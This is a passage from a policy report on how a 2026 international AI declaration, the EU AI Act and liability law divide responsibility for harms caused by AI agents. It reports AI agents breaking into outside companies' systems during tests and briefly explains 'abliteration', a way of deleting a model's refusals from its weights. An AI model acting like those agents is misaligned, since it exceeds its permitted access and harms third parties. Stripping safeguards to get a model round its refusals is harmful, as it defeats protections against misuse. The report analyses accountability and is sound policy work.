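The most important omission is the ability to act. A company's role describes its usual business, but in an emergency it matters more who can stop the model. If an agent runs on rented computers, the cloud company may be able to switch it off faster than the developer can. The state of the art also matters, because the standard rises as methods improve.

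Several signatories also have more than one role. Microsoft trains models, sells cloud computing and builds other companies' models into its products. Hugging Face hosts models, and in July it was the victim of some. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, from February 2026, deals with this by sorting activities instead of companies, and a firm can belong to several groups at once:

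- Suppliers of inputs provide data, code, evaluation methods, money, hardware or computing power.
- Companies that are active in a system's life design, build, adapt, test, deploy or operate it.
- Users apply AI systems in their own business, including banks and manufacturers.

Like the Paris Call, the guidance is voluntary, but it asks companies in all three groups to look for possible harms, reduce them and help put them right. It also builds on OECD guidelines that provide for complaints through contact points in each participating country.

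The Paris text gives specific duties only to developers and policy makers. It gives none to cloud companies or to businesses that deploy models, even though those businesses are often the first to see a model fail. It mentions evaluators only as people whom developers should support, and people who modify open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) only in connection with the damage they might do. The signatories listed by the Prime Minister of Canada include SaferAI and three other civil society organisations, which affirmed a principle of responsibility that gives them no specific duties.

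### How the AI Act divides the work

The EU's AI Act assigns duties to more of these actors. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains who counts as the provider of a model and when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider.

| Role in the AI Act | Who has it | Main duties | Specific duties in the Paris text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name | Documentation; for models with systemic risk, also evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity | Yes, for developers of frontier models |
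| Downstream provider | A company that builds somebody else's model into its own AI system | Duties for that system, which are heaviest if it is high-risk | None |
| Deployer | An organisation that uses an AI system in its work | For high-risk systems: follow the instructions, supervise, and tell the provider about problems | None |
| Downstream modifier | Somebody who changes an existing model | A provider's duties for the change, if it is large enough | None |

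The Act requires model providers to tell downstream providers what a model can and can't do, and it requires deployers to report problems back. Under Article 25, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or changes it substantially, takes over the provider's duties, and the original provider has to cooperate.

The Act also has gaps. The Digital Omnibus postponed most of its duties for high-risk systems, so they don't apply yet. The Act places no general duties on cloud companies or outside evaluators, and it doesn't count people who use AI privately as deployers.

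The Commission treats someone who fine-tunes a model as a provider only if the change takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, they have to document only the change and the new training data. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* adds that the original provider may have to comply as well, so both companies can have duties at the same time.

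### Dividing responsibility inside a company

Commitment 8 of the Code of Practice, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, divides responsibility for systemic risk among people in the same company. It sets out four tasks and suggests who should have each:

- *Oversight.* A committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, watches over how the company manages risk.
- *Ownership.* The executives who run research or products manage the risks that their own work creates, and lead the response to serious incidents.
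- *Support and monitoring.* Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, checks on that work and conducts risk assessments. This person must not also run research or products.
- *Assurance.* A head of internal audit, or somebody similar, tells the board whether the arrangements work, with help from outside the company.

Smaller companies can simplify this, for example by giving oversight to one board member. Every company has to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

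Separating ownership from monitoring is the most valuable part. When the two OpenAI employees warned about poor monitoring, the executives who answered them wanted to ship the models on time. Under Commitment 8, such a warning should also reach an executive who has no release date to meet.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, examines how companies should interpret this. It focuses on the division into four tasks, which it finds most in need of clarification, and draws on practice in other safety-critical industries to set priorities and provide a detailed checklist.

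The Paris signatories met twelve days later. The declaration's "defined responsibilities, adequate resources and independent oversight" closely match the Code, but developers in Paris promised only to work on them. Six of the companies that signed in Paris, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had also signed the Code, so they had already promised to have all three in place for their models with systemic risk. The declaration could at most spread the idea to developers that had not signed the Code.

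Commitment 8 applies only within a single company. An investigator can use it to identify which executive at a developer should have acted, but it can't settle a dispute between the developer and another party.

### When another organisation runs the test

Google's Gemini model broke into three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google didn't sign the Paris Call, but the same thing could happen with a model from a developer that did.

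Both organisations could have prevented the break-ins. The laboratory built the test environment and could have kept it off the internet. The developer could have checked the environment before giving access. It could also have stopped the model if the model was running on its own servers, but if it had handed over the weights, only the laboratory could have done so. The declaration places a duty only on the developer, and only for models within its control. It does not require evaluators to contain what they test, although the signatories want outsiders to do much more testing.

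Developers and researchers are both "committed to information sharing", so arguably both should report incidents. Neither has promised to report first, and each might assume that the other already has. The Code gives evaluators some independence, because a signatory can't normally make an independent evaluator wait more than 30 business days, about six weeks, to publish its findings. However, a laboratory that the developer pays may not count as independent. Google, which signed the Code, took longer than 30 business days to tell the public about Gemini.

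Whether the developer also has to report to the EU's AI Office depends partly on what counts as a new model. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the Commission's guidelines treat everything the original provider develops from one large pre-training run (the main stage of training) as the same model. The reporting duty could therefore apply, despite the exemption for research and testing, if the laboratory was testing an unreleased version of a model already on the European market. This argument does not apply to a model from a new training run.

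The hardest part is deciding who is responsible for the break-ins. The developer can blame the laboratory for an insecure test environment, and the laboratory can reply that a safe model wouldn't break into strangers' computers just because it could reach them. Both would be right. The Code makes it harder for a developer to hold a careless laboratory responsible, because companies promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators over their tests. Evaluators lose this protection if they intentionally do certain harmful things, so one that leaves a connection open by mistake seems to keep it. The rule has a good purpose, since few people would test models under the threat of a lawsuit. But it means somebody other than the developer needs the power to ask the laboratory what went wrong.

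European politicians disagree about whether existing law adequately covers such cases. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that the Commission's Henna Virkkunen repeatedly told a summit in Dublin in October that the AI Act sufficiently addresses the risks of autonomous agents. In the same programme, Risto Uuk says that several members of the European Parliament see gaps in the law when companies' experiments harm others.

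A developer and a laboratory could agree on most of these duties before a test. The laboratory would be responsible for containing the model, and the developer for inspecting the environment and keeping a way to cut off access. Whoever noticed a break-in would tell the victim and the other party within a day, and both would agree to answer a regulator's questions. The declaration doesn't call for such an agreement, but having one for every test would give the phrase "based on their role" a much more definite meaning.

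### When somebody removes the safeguards

Suppose a signatory publishes a capable open-weight model that refuses to help with cyberattacks. A stranger downloads it, removes the refusals and uploads the modified model, which a criminal then uses to attack a hospital. The declaration mentions one way to remove refusals, "abliteration", which finds the internal pattern that produces them and deletes it from the model's weights. This requires no retraining and little compute.

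The developer can't shut down the altered copy, so its best chance to prevent the attack comes before release. The signatories only acknowledge the risk and the importance of addressing it "while preserving the benefits of open-weight development". The Code also requires safeguards that are robust enough against attacks such as hostile fine-tuning, taking into account how the company releases the model. One suggested measure is to withhold the weights at first. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must not go ahead. The AI Act's exemptions for open-source models don't remove these obligations, since the European Commission points out that they don't cover models with systemic risk.

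EU law has also begun to hold providers responsible for missing safeguards in one narrow field. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. The ban also covers providers of general-purpose systems who fail to put reasonable safeguards in place. A similar rule for cyberattacks or weapons would go further than an acknowledgement, though lawyers would argue over which safeguards are reasonable when anyone can remove them on their own computer.

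The website that hosts the altered copy could take it down. Hugging Face, the best-known such host, signed the Paris Call, but the declaration places no duty on hosts. A strict duty could hinder researchers who study how models behave without safeguards, and copies removed from one site often reappear on another. Requiring hosts to review the most dangerous copies when somebody complains would be a modest start.

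The developer is also badly placed to report the attack, because it can't see what people do with a model on their own computers. The hospital or a security researcher would probably find out first. Under the Code, developers have to look for signs of serious incidents in press reports and social media, and tell modifiers and users where they can report them, although a criminal won't report their own attack. The Paris signatories promised nothing of this kind.

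The criminal should answer for the attack if the police can find him. The position of the person who removed the safeguards is much less clear, because the Commission's threshold for modifiers is high. If a modifier can't find out how much computing went into a model with systemic risk, the Commission's guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. By a common rule of thumb, fine-tuning takes six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a fragment of a word) of training text. Retraining a model of 400 billion parameters on ten million tokens would take about 2.4 × 10^19 operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the threshold, and abliteration takes even fewer.

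The computing-power threshold makes sense for most fine-tuning, since a company that adapts a model to its customer service shouldn't need a legal department. But computing power is a poor measure of danger when the change is the removal of safeguards. A stricter reading may be possible. Slaughter and May describe the threshold as "indicative" and the underlying test as whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing the safeguards from a model that can attack hospitals arguably does affect its systemic risk. However, the Commission treats the threshold as close to a firm rule in its FAQ, and the guidelines aren't binding, so the question would end up in court.

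The declaration doesn't cover those who modify models unless they are signatories. It also doesn't cover some of the developers whose models they modify. Meta and several Chinese companies have published widely used open-weight models, but neither Meta nor the Chinese government signed.

### For and against sharing responsibility

A good argument for dividing duties by role is that the parties have different knowledge and abilities. A hospital can't test a model for hacking skills, for example, and a developer can't see what happens on a ward. Uniform duties would be either too light to matter to OpenAI or too heavy for a small software company to meet. The OECD likewise expects a business's actions to be proportionate to its size, its involvement and the severity of the harm.

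The main objection to shared responsibility is that each party can blame another. In the open-weight case, the host can blame the person who removed the safeguards, that person can blame the criminal, and the developer can say that its original model was safe. The declaration's opening paragraphs state that no single actor "can solely manage all these risks", which is true, but every signatory can quote it as an excuse after an accident.

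This objection is much stronger against the Paris Call than against role-based duties in general. Under the AI Act, a company that substantially changes a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties, and under the Commission's draft guidance, a deployer has to report an incident itself if the provider doesn't respond within a day. These rules help prevent a duty from going unmet because each company leaves it to the other. The declaration names roles but has no such rules, and it leaves most of the roles undefined.

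Reporting is the easiest duty to share safely. Everyone who knows about an incident should have a full duty to report it, because a second report of the same break-in takes an official only a few minutes to handle, while a missing report can cause weeks of delay. Each prevention task, however, needs one named party, because two parties with the same task may each rely on the other to do it. The signatories could name these parties in a short annex that covers evaluators, hosts, cloud companies and deployers as well as developers.

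Such an annex would also need a default for tasks that nobody has accepted. The developer is the natural choice, because it knows the model best and is involved in every case. Open-weight developers could reasonably object that they can't control what strangers do with their models. Their default duty should therefore cover what they could foresee when they published the weights, including attempts to remove the safeguards.

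## Who pays when an AI system causes large or cross-border damage

Timely incident reporting does not ensure that victims are compensated. The declaration deals with compensation in one sentence. In the text on Government.nl, policy makers recognise that legal frameworks should "clarify responsibilities and accountability in case of large-scale damages", both to protect the people affected, including when harm crosses borders, and to give AI companies legal certainty.

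The signatories did not choose a liability rule or define how much damage counts as large-scale, and the declaration never uses the word "liability". A law could be clear whether it made developers pay for all the damage their models cause or capped their payments at a token sum. The aim of protecting those affected rules out a token cap but leaves almost every other option open.

### How the rule decides who pays

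Lawmakers have five main tools:

- *Fault.* A party pays only if it was careless and its carelessness caused the harm.
- *Strict liability.* A party pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was.
- *Channelling.* The law names one party that victims can sue and protects the others from claims, even if they were careless.
- *A cap.* The law limits how much the liable party has to pay.
- *Compulsory insurance.* A company must hold enough cover before it may operate.

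Fault and strict liability are alternatives. Lawmakers can add channelling, a cap or insurance to either.

Suppose a delivery company uses an AI agent to plan its routes. The developer told customers to manually approve the agent's actions on outside systems, but the delivery company switched approval off to save time. The agent breaks into a payment network that was delaying the company's orders, and shops in Norway and Finland lose €1 billion. A court finds that the developer took every reasonable precaution and that the delivery company was careless. The developer is rich, but the delivery company has only €100 million.

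| Rule (amounts in € million) | Developer | Delivery company | Insurer | Shops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 0 | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| Fault, with €400 million of compulsory insurance for the delivery company | 0 | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Strict liability for the developer, which can recover money from the careless company | 900 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Strict liability channelled to the developer | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
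| The same, with a cap of €300 million | 300 | 0 | 0 | 700 |
| The same cap, with compulsory insurance up to the cap | 0 | 0 | 300 | 700 |

Under the fault rule, the careless company should pay but can't afford to. Strict liability compensates the shops in full, but most of the money comes from a developer that had tried to prevent the accident. With channelling, the shops don't have to work out whom to sue, but the careless company isn't liable. Once there is a cap, insurance adds nothing for the shops here because this developer is rich. If it had only €50 million and no insurance, the shops would get €50 million instead of €300 million.

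If the court had found nobody careless, the fault rule would have left the shops with the whole loss. This could easily happen with AI agents, because even careful companies can't predict everything their agents will do.

Strict liability is gaining support as a way to make AI companies take safety seriously, according to Kahn (2026) in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that OpenAI's Sam Altman has floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

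Kahn also lists objections to strict liability: it might not work, it could curtail open-source development, and it might push AI companies into their customers' business. The last could happen in the example, where a developer that has to pay for a customer's careless settings may prefer to plan the deliveries itself. The open-source objection is more serious, because the developer has no control over downloaded copies. Strict liability also deters less once the possible damage exceeds what a company owns. A developer that would go bankrupt from €1 billion in claims has no more financial reason to prevent a €10 billion accident than a €1 billion one.

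None of the rules in the table helps if nobody can trace the agent. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, argues that company liability suits a case like the Hugging Face breach but does not cover AI agents that have no owner. In that case, only a compensation fund or the victims' own insurance would pay.

### What the EU's new product liability law covers

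The EU is about to replace its 1985 product liability rules. The revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products whether or not they were careless. It covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that this is a day earlier than in the original text, which was later corrected.

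A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Victims have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the adopted text from the Council of the EU makes this easier. Once a claim is plausible, the company must disclose relevant evidence, or the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions.

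The directive compensates only people, not companies, and only for three kinds of damage:

- death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work.

Financial losses that result from such damage, like wages lost after an injury, also count, but other financial losses do not. For example, the directive would not help JPMorgan Chase customers who lose money after giving their login details to an AI agent. The bank warned in October that these customers will bear any losses themselves (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026).

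The new directive is better for victims of mass injuries because it removes countries' option to cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products, which the 1985 directive allowed at €70 million or more. But much of the damage that AI agents are likely to do falls outside the new directive. The shops in the example would get nothing under it, because they are companies and lost only revenue.

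Hugging Face would also get nothing, because it is a company. An individual harmed by that breach would face another obstacle. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, and one of the attacking models was an unreleased research model. The directive covers the destruction or corruption of data, but not theft by copying, such as when an agent copies a patient's file. The patient could seek compensation under EU data protection law, but only for a breach of that law.

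Victims normally can't rely on a directive against a company until their country has written it into national law. In August, Reed Smith counted only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania as having done so for the EU Product Liability Directive. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) adds Slovakia and lists Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania as unfinished. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), and the new rules start on 9 December, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). At least five of the 27 member states have therefore passed the necessary laws.

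None of the three EU countries that signed the Paris Call had finished legislating by August. The Netherlands had a bill before parliament, Finland had a draft, and France had not published a draft.

The directive generally forbids countries to be stricter or more lenient, but it lets them choose whether to allow the "development risk defence". Under this defence, a manufacturer doesn't pay if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. According to Reed Smith, Germany keeps the defence and Finland will continue to exclude it. Developers often can't explain why a model misbehaved, so they have a good chance of using the defence where it exists. A person injured by an AI agent could therefore receive compensation in Finland but not for the same injury in Germany.

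### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have kept the fault rule but made it easier to prove that somebody's carelessness with an AI system had caused harm. It was aimed at much of what the product rules leave out, since companies as well as private people could have used it and it would have covered financial losses wherever national law did. The Commission withdrew it in 2025.

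In a debate on 22 October 2026, members of the European Parliament called for the return of the withdrawn liability proposal. Commissioner Jozef Síkela replied that the Commission had supported it but national governments were very reluctant (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a new liability act that also covers testing and development, which would close the gap for unreleased models.

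Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, countered that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, Stanciuc reports. That does not answer the victims' complaint, because fines can punish a company without compensating anyone, as Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, points out. Síkela had a better argument, that the revised product rules already cover some cases, but they don't cover business losses or most accidents in testing. The disagreement doesn't quite follow party lines, since the German conservative Axel Voss wants liability requirements as part of an international inspection regime.

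Reviving the 2022 text would help the shops in the example prove their case against the delivery company, but it would not help them collect more than €100 million. It also would not help victims of an accident in which everybody had been careful.

### What American law offers

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, lets victims sue and prosecutors bring charges. Fischer and Presta explain that it requires proof that the attacker "intentionally" accessed a computer without authorisation. Congress was thinking of human hackers, who choose their targets.

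An autonomous agent can choose its own target, but it can't be held legally responsible for the choice. OpenAI's staff meant the agents to hack a test environment, and OpenAI writes in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the agents "were not instructed to target Hugging Face". A model is not a legal person, so its aims don't count as anybody's intent, and an employee who never thought of Hugging Face did not intend to enter its servers. Perversely, the law therefore makes it harder to sue the company that launched an agent the more freely that agent chooses its targets.

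Everyone now knows whose agents were involved in the 2026 cases, so Fischer and Presta go too far, at least for those cases, when they conclude that no clear responsible party can be identified when AI systems act by themselves. The cases still lack a person with the intent that the hacking law requires, but repeating the same experiment might establish it. In American tort law, the law of civil wrongs, people generally intend a result if they know it is substantially certain to follow. A developer that runs the same experiment after several escapes would therefore be in a weaker position than one that was surprised the first time. It is uncertain whether a court would read the hacking law this way.

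On 29 September, the campaign group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law over the Hugging Face breach, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". The group wants a court order, not damages, to keep OpenAI and its agents out of other people's computers, so a victory would not compensate anyone. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*.

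Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that existing laws may offer some ways to hold developers responsible. The most obvious is negligence, which requires the victim to show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to meet it and so caused the harm. The odd message board that an OpenAI team saw in May would be useful evidence because it suggests that the company could have foreseen trouble. But American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, so the shops might fail here too.

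A bolder option is to treat advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity, like blasting with explosives. Anyone who carries out such an activity is strictly liable, because some danger remains however careful they are. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI qualifies because nobody can fully remove the risk it poses to digital infrastructure.

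Courts also ask whether an activity is common, so the argument is stronger for running hundreds of hacking agents with reduced safeguards than for writing emails with a chatbot. The rule would therefore suit the kind of testing that the EU's product rules mostly leave out. However, courts have applied it mainly to physical harm, and extending it to data and lost revenue would be a large step. The principle Senator Josh Hawley wants, "if you break it, you pay for it", would probably need a new statute.

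### Which court, which law, and how to collect

When the damage is in another country, even a victim with a good claim has to settle three more questions. Suppose an American developer's agent gets into a Finnish hospital's computers and corrupts a patient's record, and the patient receives the wrong drug and suffers lasting injury.

The patient can probably sue in Finland, where the injury happened, or in the developer's home state. A Finnish court is closer and cheaper, but an American judgment is easier to enforce against an American company. If the agent is a marketed product and its manufacturer is based outside the EU, the Council of the EU text also makes the manufacturer's importer or authorised representative in the EU liable. The AI Act requires most non-EU providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative, and the product directive defines the term broadly enough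 that this representative might have to pay. The patient could then sue the representative in Europe, though the representative may not have much money.

EU courts normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurs, with special rules for products, so damage by one AI agent in ten countries can fall under ten sets of rules. American courts use their own states' tests to decide which law applies, and may choose a different law for the same accident. A developer can settle the choice of law with its customers by contract, but not with an injured patient who never agreed to its terms of service.

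Courts in EU countries enforce each other's judgments almost automatically. But a patient who wins in Finland against a developer whose assets are in California has to ask a court there to recognise the judgment before collecting. Most American states recognise foreign judgments if the foreign court had proper jurisdiction, which the developer would contest.

A 2019 Hague convention makes it easier to enforce judgments abroad, but the United States, which signed it, does not seem to have ratified it. The convention's rule for accidents also covers only death, injury and damage to physical property, and applies only if the act that caused the harm took place in the country whose court gave the judgment. The developer would argue that it acted in California, so the rule does not cover a foreign court's judgment.

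Nuclear law shows that governments can answer all three questions in advance. Under the Paris Convention of 1960, only the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for an accident, even without fault, and it must hold insurance or similar security. The courts of the country where the accident happened normally hear all the claims, and the other member countries enforce their judgments. Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom belong to both the convention and the Paris Call.

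Copying the convention for AI would be difficult, because a reactor has a fixed location and a licensed operator, while an AI agent can do damage in many countries within an hour. Negotiators would have to choose between the courts of the victims' countries and those of the developer's country.

### Whether liability discourages reporting

A company that expects lawsuits has a reason not to report an incident, because the report would contain much of what a claimant's lawyer needs. The Commission's template states that a report is no admission of wrongdoing, but this offers limited comfort, since the report can still be useful evidence. act legal compares the statement to how data breach notices are treated, which don't automatically lead to sanctions, but leaves open whether the principle will hold in practice.

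A developer can have a strong financial incentive not to report an incident. Suppose a break-in has caused €100 million of damage, and the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that anyone will trace it. Silence then has an expected cost of €30 million, while reporting costs €100 million if the victims sue and win. A penalty for concealment, added to the damages, would have to exceed about €233 million to make silence more expensive, because 30% of €333 million is €100 million. If better tracing raised the chance of discovery to 60%, a penalty of about €67 million would be enough. This calculation leaves out companies' concern for their reputation and the wish of some to behave well.

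GovAI wants governments to pilot safe harbours, which are legal promises, within stated limits, not to use information reported in good faith against whoever reported it. German data protection law already contains one. Authorities need a company's consent to use its notice of a data breach in penalty proceedings against it, but the people whose data leaked can still claim compensation.

One objection to immunity is that it weakens deterrence. A company that can escape the consequences of an accident by admitting to it has less reason to prevent one, and victims lose their compensation so that others can learn from what happened to them. This objection seems decisive against full immunity from damages.

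This objection is much weaker against a safe harbour that protects only the report. Regulators could not base a fine on the report and claimants could not present it in court, but victims could still sue, ask for the developer's logs and use them to prove their case. The protection would lapse if the developer reported late, left out important facts or had been reckless. An accident would still cost the developer nearly as much as it would without the safe harbour, so the developer would have nearly as much reason to prevent one.

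This reply has limits. In the example, the developer mainly fears the €100 million in damages, which a narrow safe harbour leaves in place. Victims also learn from the report whom to sue, and no rule of evidence can undo that. Governments would therefore also need penalties for concealment and better ways of tracing agents. American lawmakers could offer more by exempting companies that report promptly from punitive damages, which courts add to compensation for the victim's actual loss. Victims would still recover what they had lost. GovAI is right to suggest a pilot, since nobody yet knows how AI companies would respond.

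### Does clear liability serve both sides?

The Paris signatories assume that clear law will help both victims and AI companies. It helps victims only if the rule favours them and the liable party can pay. The €300 million cap in the delivery example is the clearest rule in the table, yet the shops still lose €700 million. Without insurance, even a rule that favours victims may not compensate them fully after a very large accident.

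Companies have a strong interest in clear liability rules. They can insure against a risk only if an insurer can estimate it, and cautious customers want to know who will pay for damage before they let an agent into their systems. But a developer may prefer vague law if it expects few victims to find a lawyer, trace the agent and win. Some companies will therefore resist a clear rule that makes them pay, even if they signed the Paris Call.

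The assumption also requires that lawmakers can write clear rules for a technology that changes every few months. The EU's experience is mixed, since its new product rules took four years to go from proposal to start date, and judges will still have to decide what safety people are "entitled to expect" from an AI agent. A rule that made developers pay for any unauthorised break-in by their agents would leave less to argue about, because courts can usually tell from logs whether one happened.

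Legal clarity is hardest to achieve across borders. Even if one country makes its own law clear, companies still face dozens of other countries' laws, and its citizens may hold judgments they can't enforce abroad. The nine governments could begin by agreeing to enforce each other's judgments on AI damage. That would help against Mistral AI in France or Cohere in Canada, but not against the American developers that signed.
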